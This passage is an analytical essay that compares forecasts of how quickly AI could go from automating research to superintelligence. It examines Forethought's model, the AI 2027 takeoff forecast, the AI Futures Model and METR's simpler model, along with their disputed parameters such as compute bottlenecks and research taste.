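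Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, might allow a thousand times as many copies that each think four times faster and are considerably more capable. On that estimate, a company with 30,000 AI workers at the level of top experts would then have 30 million superhuman ones. In the median run above, software alone produces that increase in a little over two years. But the original 30,000, working tirelessly at 30 times human speed, might already be dangerous, in which case the interval would be over before the model's starting point.

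The error could also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the wider world. AI might rapidly get better at the narrow ones, where a computer can easily check each result, while a lack of suitable data holds back the broad ones. The AI company's efficiency figures would then rise explosively with no matching rise in, say, its AI's skill at manipulating people. Forethought's model cannot represent this because it uses a single number for software.

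### How far can software go?

Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling is the weakest part of the model. To estimate how far software could surpass human learning, they list seven possible sources of improvement and multiply the gains. For example, better-chosen training material might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, and a better learning algorithm than the one evolution produced might contribute a factor of 3 to 30. It is hard to see why the second figure should stop at 30 rather than 300 or three million. Known physical limits hardly constrain it, and Davidson and Houlden give no other reason. Their high guesses multiply to about 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to ten because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. They call the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty and admit to a fair amount of guesswork.

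The estimated ceiling could also be too high, or r could fall sharply long before software reaches it. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had documented for a language model was 100-fold over three years. Several of the later improvements might need experiments too large for a fixed stock of chips.

The assumed ceiling on software progress affects the ten-year result much more than the three-year one. At the median r of 1.2, removing the ceiling shortens the time needed for three years of progress only from about seven months to six. Ten years of progress is 80 doublings, and the median ceiling is at 88, so in the median run r is close to zero by then and software effectively never gets there. With no ceiling, it would take about ten months. The 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year therefore depends largely on the guess about the ceiling, while the 60% chance of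 three years' progress depends mainly on r and the initial speed-up.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

The most serious dispute is about experiments. Researchers rarely know whether an idea in AI works until they try it, and trying it takes computing power. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If a company minimising its costs responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour without adding chips eventually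 stops helping.

Forethought's model sets the elasticity at exactly 1. Computing power then reduces the value of extra labour, as α does in the equations, but never imposes a maximum. With an elasticity below 1 there is one. The usual formula, with equal weights on labour and computing power, is

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity. If C stays at its present level and L grows without limit, a negative ρ caps the research input at 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reads this cap as the greatest possible speed-up of software progress:

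| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No maximum |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research, so they used the figure for American manufacturing, about 0.7. At that value, they argue, a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also point out that, of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year, which suggests that experiments matter to software progress. Research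 tools have also automated parts of scientists' work for decades without setting off an explosion. They conclude that a software-only takeoff is unlikely.

The manufacturing figure would change the interval considerably. If software can never improve more than six times faster than before, each doubling takes at least half a month. The 24 doublings in three years of progress would then take at least a year, even if ideas never get harder to find.

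Davidson replies that a cap of six is implausible. It would mean that even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold, although they could fix bugs before running an experiment, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. A washing-machine factory offers few comparable savings. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas ASARA would change it by orders of magnitude, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones.

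Davidson's most interesting reply is that research is limited by the number of experiments, not by computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and those need more computing power as AI advances. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Davidson argues that if they were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it did not.

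He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the cap has little effect until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute for training will rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

### What the data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and they asked how strongly the companies had shifted towards computing power in response.

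The basic model puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 2.58, well within the range where labour can replace chips. A second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The estimate then falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates use the same data but imply opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible. If the elasticity is below 1, the model explodes only if software improvements get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers alone would also have set off an explosion.

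Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, even though their model treats it as the critical input. The one-third figure came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research computing power and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same for every company and year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

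Even an elasticity of 1 may not be enough for an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives computing power about two thirds of the weight in research, while Forethought gives it half. That leaves labour with a third, so the returns to labour alone are about a third of the returns to all research inputs together, which puts them below 1. Changing α from one half to one third in Forethought's median equations, with λ and β unchanged, lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8. This objection is simpler than the one about a hard cap, and perhaps more damaging, because it keeps the form of Forethought's model and changes only the value of α.

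Two papers from the autumn of 2026 leave the question about as open as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and test for a self-sustaining acceleration differently. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They roughly estimate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself, and that since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. They think the 9% figure is rising, but it comes from a period when people still did much of the research, so it is weak evidence about what would happen after ASARA.

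Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces r with separate returns to efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform) and capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, because improving efficiency alone leaves human tasks as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli puts the returns to capability at 3.45 and the returns to efficiency at only 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The model explodes in 49% of simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

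The elasticity in this model is between research tasks, with a central value of 0.61. The model can produce an explosion even when the elasticity is below 1, because AI keeps taking over the remaining human tasks. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to rebut Erdil and Barnett's argument, and it doesn't estimate a duration.

It adds a clearer idea of which missing number matters most, which is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the simulated cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explodes, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

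## How does AI 2027 get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year?

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* also holds the number of chips fixed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a thought experiment instead of an estimate of r. They imagine a company that has just built a superhuman coder but doesn't let its staff use it for research, and guess how many years the staff would need to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) on the same chips. They then divide that time by how much the AI would speed up the research if the company did use it. They do the same for the steps from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

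Better AI gives more uplift, so each milestone has its own value, and the uplift climbs gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Uplift for software research | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
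| SIAR | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

In the story, superintelligence arrives four months before the forecast's median date. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after settling the story's dates, and Lifland told AXRP that changing the story's pace would have taken a lot of work. The forecast's ranges are so wide that they found the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

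### Four years of research in five months

The uplift rises from 5 to 25 between SC and SAR, which are four human-only years of progress apart. A human-only year of progress is what the staff would achieve in a year without AI. The uplift grows by the same percentage, about 50%, with each of these years.

| Human-only year | Uplift during it | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 60 days |
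| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 40 days |
| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 18 days |

The total is 145 days, or 0.4 years. A formula gives the same result for any step:

calendar years = human-only years × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a),

where a is the uplift at the start, b is the uplift at the end and ln is the natural logarithm. From SC to SAR, this is 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61 = 0.40 years. The published median is 0.3 because Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a SAR. Counting those cases as zero brings the median down to about a third of a year.

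From SAR to SIAR, the formula gives 19 × 0.036 ÷ 2.30 = 0.30 years. From SIAR to ASI, it gives 95 × 0.0035 ÷ 2.08 = 0.16 years, or about two months. Both results match the published medians. The forecasters write that "The interpolation is done exponentially", which could also mean that the uplift grows by a fixed percentage each month. But then the two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, which doesn't match the published medians.

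The three medians add up to between nine and ten months, but the median for the whole transition is thirteen. The long tails account for the difference, as they do for Lifland's dates for the automated coder and TED-AI.

In a median run, about four months pass between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). During that time, AI could do all the coding for an interpretability study, but people would still have to design it.

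### Where the uplifts come from

A superhuman coder doesn't bring the company any more chips, so its uplift has to come from using the existing ones better. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each improvement would be worth:

- With almost no waiting for code, the company could give all its chips to its most promising project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Teams would look for ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
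- The AI could catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one AI might share blind spots, which could cost up to a fifth of the speed.

Multiplying these guesses gives an uplift of 5.8, which the forecasters rounded down to 5. Extending the method to a SAR gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this also counts against the 5, which comes from the same kind of reasoning.

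For the SAR they relied on surveys instead. One calculation starts with human researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, to get 26.

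The factor of 3 for extra workers includes research that doesn't need compute-heavy experiments, and the forecasters give interpretability as an example. If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow interpretability less than it would slow the training of stronger models.

Their other calculation starts with the survey of five researchers that Forethought also used, which implies that software would improve about ten times faster. They multiplied this by 2.5 to account for skill and got a speedup of 24 times. The forecasters were surprised at how closely the two methods agreed, but both use the same factor of 2.5, which they derived from the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Forethought's median estimate of the speedup from ASARA, which is less skilled, is 8 times.

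The same friends' median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, which multiplies the uplift by about ten, to 250. For ASI, the forecasters multiplied by a further 8, a factor based mostly on judgement. These estimates assume that better taste continues to speed up progress far above the human range. The forecasters see no sign of diminishing returns among the best humans and think it would be a strange coincidence if those humans were close to the limit.

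The simulation uses a single value for each uplift, so its published date ranges leave out uncertainty about the uplifts. The survey-based estimate of a SAR's uplift is 26, with a 90% range from 8 to 139. If a SAR gave an uplift of 8 and a SIAR ten times that, the 19 human-only years between them would take eleven months. With the same tenfold ratio but a SAR uplift of 139, they would take about twenty days.

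### Where the human-only years come from

For the step from SC to SAR, the forecasters considered why the first superhuman coder might fall short as a researcher:

| What the company would have to do | Probability | Human-only years (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the SC is already a SAR or very close to one | 15% | 0 |
| Train the missing skills, with no more computing power than the SC needed | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
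| Train the missing skills, with much more computing power or better algorithms | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |
| Solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from far less data | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |

The company might train an AI to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or to manage a team of coders as they replicate a paper. Judging whether a piece of research was worth doing is much harder than checking whether a program passes its tests. The forecasters think whatever solved this problem for the messier coding tasks might work again. If it didn't, the company would face the scientific problem in the last row.

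Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected a slower start. Their combined median for the time from SC to SAR was 0.55 years, nearly twice the main forecast, with a range from zero to 2.1 years. Three of them also gave a median of one year for the step from SAR to SIAR, even though they thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for it, compared with 19 in the main forecast. This implies that they expected AI to speed up research by an average of roughly 11 times during that step, rather than 64.

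Kokotajlo supplied the starting ideas for the human-only estimates, and Lifland extended them to the later milestones. They assume that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done about ten years of research at the 2025 pace. Getting from there to a SAR takes another five years in their median case, which multiplies the total by 1.5. By definition, SIAR is twice as far above SAR as SAR is above the median researcher, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34. The step from SAR to SIAR therefore takes about 19 years.

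Lifland guessed that going from SIAR to ASI would require one and a half times as much improvement in AI as going from SAR to SIAR. With every input at its median, the step would take about 80 human-only years. The simulation's median is 95.

### How one guess becomes a million years

Nearly everything after the SAR depends on the forecasters' guess that five years separate the median researcher from the SAR. Their 80% range for this gap is 1 to 25 years. The next table shows what their formulas give for three values of the gap, with the uplifts and the size of the final jump held at their central values.

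| Years from median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR, human-only | SAR to SIAR, calendar time | SIAR to ASI, human-only | SIAR to ASI, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 years | 13 days | 4.4 years | 3 days |
| 5 | 19 years | 3.5 months | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 25 | 394 years | 6 years | 18,000 years | 30 years |

A fivefold error in one intuitive guess turns a wait of about five months into either two weeks or 36 years. (The published range for the step from SAR to SIAR ends at 56 calendar years. This looks like a slip, because 380 human-only years come to about six, and the range of dates for SIAR ends in 2034.)

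Uncertainty about the size of the final jump widens the range for the last step to between 2.4 and 1,000,000 human-only years. At the forecast's uplifts, that is between a day or two and about 1,700 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but a far lower figure would still rule out a one-year takeoff. About 600 human-only years, six times the median, would make the last step alone take a year.

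Kokotajlo and Lifland also put the r implied by the five-year guess at about 4, because 50% more research makes AI researchers about five times as productive. Forethought's median is 1.2. With that value in Kokotajlo and Lifland's formulas, getting from SAR to SIAR would take about 520 human-only years instead of 19, and eight calendar years instead of three and a half months. The comparison is rough because the two groups measure software progress slightly differently.

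The forecasters attribute the disagreement to how each side counts new abilities. Davidson mainly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. The forecasters would also ask how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new AI, which might be an enormous amount. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who they think could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for new abilities, but the forecasters think this is too little. Their argument for an r above 1.2 is reasonable, but they have no measurement that supports 4.

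### What critics dispute

A process can't go faster than its slowest part allows, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. The LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to takeoff. In an example from the post's comments, AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is little better than people at ten of them, which make up 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster, however good AI was at everything else.

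Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the mix of activities in research can change. An AI that chose much better experiments would need fewer of them, so research could more than double in speed even if experiments had taken up half the time and each one ran no faster. In the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by definition matches the best people at every part of the job, so the activities that are hardest to automate delay its arrival but don't limit how much it speeds up research afterwards. The post's writer accepted this, and agreed that the remaining disagreement was mostly about the human-only years.

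The human-only years are also the estimates with the least evidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the estimate of about five years from SC to SAR "not well grounded". Greenblatt agreed but said people have to guess at such numbers, and he knew of no better approach. His own guess is three to ten years. He points out that the field went from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to GPT-4 in about a decade, though much of that progress came from more computing power. He also expects a superhuman coder to give an uplift of about 3 instead of 5. With his numbers, the step from SC to SAR takes between five and seventeen months.

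Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years. Nobody has seen a research field work for decades with a fixed stock of chips, so experts have no comparable case to base an estimate on.

The dispute over computing power for experiments arises here too. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 story for publication, sets out the sceptics' case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Smarter researchers might get more out of each chip, but AI would have to be smarter than human researchers before that helped, so it couldn't start the intelligence explosion. Alexander replies that many small gains are available earlier and that they compound. His evidence is the list of guesses and the surveys behind the uplifts, so sceptics who distrust those have little reason to change their minds.

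The forecast holds the number of chips fixed, which affects the long tail more than the median. In a one-year takeoff, a company couldn't add enough chips to change the result much. But in the slow runs, the simulated company is still using its 2027 chips in 2100, which no real company would do. More chips would shorten many of those runs, so the forecast probably overstates the chance of a very long interval. The AI Futures Project's later model lets the chip supply grow.

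The step from SIAR to ASI takes AI from being vastly better than people at AI research to being vastly better at everything, including persuasion and strategy. Lifland allowed only about half a SAR-to-SIAR jump for this widening. When a commenter on the Amdahl's law post called the assumption under-argued, one of the forecasters agreed, saying "we didn't get around to it". The short defence is that planning and persistence carry over from one field to another, and that an AI which learns efficiently could soon pick up whatever else it needed. If these skills carry over badly, AI could excel at research but lag in other fields for much longer than two months.

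### Errors in the arrival date

The best-known technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerns when the superhuman coder arrives, not what happens afterwards. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated the date partly by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected that one of its two main curves always reaches an infinite task length within a few years, however short the tasks AI can do at the start. When applied to past years, the forecast's formula for how much AI speeds up research also implied that AI had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its unassisted speed.

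*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends the curve but admits that a bug in the uplift calculation had made the arrival date about nine months too early. Fixing the bug and making other corrections moved Lifland's median in the task-length model from August 2027 to November 2029.

The bug hardly affects takeoff. The code made the whole uplift grow geometrically, when only the part above 1 should have. This matters a lot when the uplift starts at 1.1, but it starts at 5 in the step from SC to SAR, and correcting the formula lengthens that step by only about three days.

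Lifland told AXRP that the arrival model also wrongly treated an uplift of 2 as a doubling of the speed of progress, even though improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its human-only years and its uplifts refer to the same stage of research, so the human-only estimate should already include any added difficulty.

Lifland expects a slower takeoff if full automation of coding comes later, because a late arrival would suggest that each gain in ability requires more computing power and research than he had thought. The one-year median for takeoff assumes a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so it applies to a world in which AI progress has turned out to be relatively easy.

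## What replaced the AI 2027 model, and what does it forecast now?

*AI 2027* came with one forecast of when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive and another of what would happen next. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that follows AI progress from the 2010s to the limits of intelligence and accounts for growth in the supply of chips. It typically forecasts a slower takeoff than the old model. In early 2026, Lifland's median for the time from automated coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) was two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half. The old forecast's median was thirteen months, measured from SC, which is a more demanding milestone than AC.

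### Coding, then taste, then self-improvement

The first stage of the model ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. To estimate that date, the December version extends a trend found by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates each new AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%.

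The forecasters tie the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar. Slower growth in chips or staff therefore slows the trend, and AI's help with research speeds it up. Lifland also thinks there is a 90% chance that each doubling of the time horizon will take less additional effective compute than the one before. He told AXRP that an AI that can do a hundred-year task already has most of the skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many different skills.

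The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches the best human's. Lifland recalls that in the model, even infinite coding labour speeds up software research only by a factor of about 15, because chips for experiments are limited. Any further speedup has to come from better research taste, so this stage is short if the AC already has good taste or improves quickly.

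In a spot check, Kokotajlo found that the simulated AI matched a company's median researcher in research taste by the time it was speeding up coding about tenfold. If this skill carries over to safety work, AI could design passable interpretability experiments, as well as code them, from around the start of the second stage.

In the third stage, AI research no longer needs people. Some simulated companies go from SAR to ASI within months. At others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and they reach ASI only after adding more chips.

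### When better taste feeds on itself

The fastest runs usually include what the forecasters call a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, even without more chips or faster coding.

Kokotajlo argued for this possibility in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. The best researchers may learn ten times as much from each experiment as researchers at the 90th percentile, yet the two groups have nearly the same brain size and amount of experience. He reasoned that if such small differences have such large effects, human taste is probably far from a limit. An AI with enough taste might not need new experiments, because it could work out the next design from old ones. Greenblatt replied that developers could train AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which would be very hard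 to do with people.

This is a good argument that there is room above the human level. It says much less about how quickly AI would move into that room, and a singularity depends on the speed. In the model, two numbers decide the matter:

- M is how many orders of magnitude of research taste AI gains when software becomes ten times as efficient.
- β is how many orders of magnitude the total research done to date must grow to make software ten times as efficient. It is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

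A taste-only singularity happens if M is greater than β. With Lifland's median inputs in December, M was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so it narrowly fails to happen. By the time AI's taste has doubled, software has become about 16 times as efficient. The next 16-fold improvement takes about 2.4 times as much research as the last one, but the company is doing research only twice as fast. The second doubling of taste therefore takes 2.4 ÷ 2, or 1.2 times as long as the first. In general,

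next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(β/M − 1).

In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The gap between 20% longer and 30% shorter compounds with each doubling. In the next table, the first doubling takes four months, an invented figure, and only taste improves.

| Each doubling compared with the last | First | Third | Sixth | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
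| 50% shorter (the model's limit) | 4 months | 1 month | 4 days | 8 months |
| 30% shorter (AI 2027) | 4 months | 2 months | 20 days | 12 months |
| The same | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 years |
| 20% longer (AI Futures Model, median) | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |

Six doublings make research 64 times faster, which is a little less than the rise in uplift from SAR to ASI in AI 2027.

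The ratio M/β corresponds to r, the returns to software research, in Forethought's model. It is about 0.8, compared with Forethought's median of 1.2 and roughly 2 for AI 2027. (Kokotajlo and Lifland originally put AI 2027's r at about 4, but the December post gives 2.77 and 1.56 for different parts of the old model.) The comparison with Forethought is loose because Forethought counts every way better software adds to AI labour, while M covers only taste.

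The forecasters fit β to the history of AI progress. They build M from two shaky estimates. The first is how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, which comes mostly from surveys. The second is the taste slope, which is how quickly AI moves up the range of human research taste as effective compute grows. Lifland estimated it from how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. The new model's doublings are slower than the old one's, and the AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to the taste slope.

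The model also extends the scale of human research taste far past the best human. It places a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) three times as far above the median researcher as the best human is. If the best human gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does, a SIAR gets about 50 times as much (3.7³). With M at 0.248, going from SAR to SIAR takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or four to five years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Nobody has evidence about taste that far above the best human, and the scale may well stop working before that point.

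### What the simulation gives and what the forecasters believe

Runs vary widely around the median. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of runs have a taste-only singularity, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Progress can also be fast without a singularity, because the company keeps adding chips and coding automation still helps a little. The new model is therefore less all-or-nothing than the old one, which held the number of chips fixed.

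Lifland does not simply accept the output. He publishes the model's figures next to his own:

| AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |
| 80th percentile | | About 10 years |

(The start point matters here too. Counted from SC instead of AC, the model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median.)

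He expects a faster takeoff mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, makes chips and speeds up the wider economy. These take longer than better software to have an effect, so he barely changes the one-year figure but raises the three-year figure a lot. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to kinds of research that need fewer chips. He thinks the model's unknown mistakes probably make its forecast takeoff too fast, but he gives this less weight than the omissions.

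AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's median date for the AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median date for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was a year and a half earlier. He therefore used his own judgement to move the two dates about three years closer together. The model's equations alone give around five years between AC and ASI, and his adjustments reduce that to two. This difference matters more for planning safety research than most of the disputes about inputs.

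Kokotajlo makes similar corrections but starts from inputs that produce a faster takeoff. His median taste slope is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for Lifland at the time. Lifland called this slope "by far the most important parameter for takeoff" in an April 2026 comment on the AI Futures Project blog. Using Lifland's slope in Kokotajlo's version of the model, with nothing else changed, lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

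Kokotajlo considers this the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't trust it much on arrival dates and trusts it even less on takeoff. When the model came out, he expected little evidence about takeoff to arrive during 2026, and he thought disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than particular input values. Among other things, he wanted to look harder at serial bottlenecks, the steps that have to happen one after another no matter how many chips a company has.

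### Does an early coder mean a fast takeoff?

In the model, an early automated coder (AC) is usually followed by a fast takeoff. As with AI 2027, an early arrival suggests that capability takes little computing power and research, both before the AC and after it. The forecasters also assume that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste. Among runs in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all runs.

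Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. If the AC arrives late, companies will already have enormous numbers of chips, and the first methods to reach each milestone will probably use them inefficiently. AI researchers could then quickly make those methods much more efficient, so part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast.

If the model is right, an early AC leaves little time to develop interpretability methods beforehand or to use them for validation afterwards. If Kokotajlo's doubt is right, a late AC would allow more preparation but would not lengthen the interval between AC and ASI, so the methods would have to be ready before AC arrived.

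### METR's simpler model

The model's arrival date has drawn the sharpest criticism. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, whose measurements the first stage relies on, published a rival model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this parameter's value.

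The time horizon directly affects only the first stage, so a 21-year swing in the arrival date does not imply a 21-year swing in the interval from AC to ASI. Once the AC exists, the time horizon keeps growing in the simulation but has no direct effect on the results, which depend on taste, coding efficiency and chips. The arrival date does have indirect effects, since a takeoff in 2049 would begin with many more chips but a more slowly growing supply. Kwa's criticism therefore gives little reason to think the takeoff estimates are wrong, but it doesn't support them either, because he did not examine the taste slope they depend on.

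Kwa's own model has eight parameters and makes deliberately cautious assumptions. It assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research and that the automated tasks can't make up for the ones people still do, and it doesn't use time horizons. Automating a share *f* of the work multiplies research labour by at most 1/(1 − *f*), which was the smallest boost in Davidson's model. Kwa assumes that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and his median date for it to reach 99% is around the middle of 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

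Kwa says his model forecasts arrival dates, not takeoff, because it doesn't model research taste separately. But it does cover a longer version of the interval. By his estimates, about six and a half years separate AI that does a quarter to a half of AI research from AI that does nearly all of it. Davidson's median for going from 20% to 100% of research tasks was 4.3 years. The definitions don't match exactly, and Kwa's inputs are educated guesses, but if he is roughly right about 2026, AI has already passed the 20% at which Davidson's interval for research begins.

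### What changed during 2026

The forecasters have updated the model twice. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its AC dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and small changes to his takeoff inputs made the takeoff he forecasts slightly faster.

The AI Futures Project's August update addressed the weakness Kwa had criticised. By then the forecasters were also unhappy with the time horizon. In April, Kokotajlo's median guess had been that an AC needs a time horizon of one year at 80% success, while Lifland's was 125 years. The forecasters now combine the time horizon with two other anchors, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, and give coding uplift the most weight.

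The uplift method assumes that the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, based partly on company surveys. He put the doubling time at five months and guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model adds some acceleration.

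All three anchors gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed, for each method, the level at which coding counts as automated. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The new anchors affect when the interval starts, not how long it lasts.

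Other changes in August do affect the length of takeoff. Earlier versions left out the time it takes to retrain a model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The simulation now includes the leading company's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Retraining had little effect in Forethought's model, but in that model AI developers shorten their training runs to compensate.

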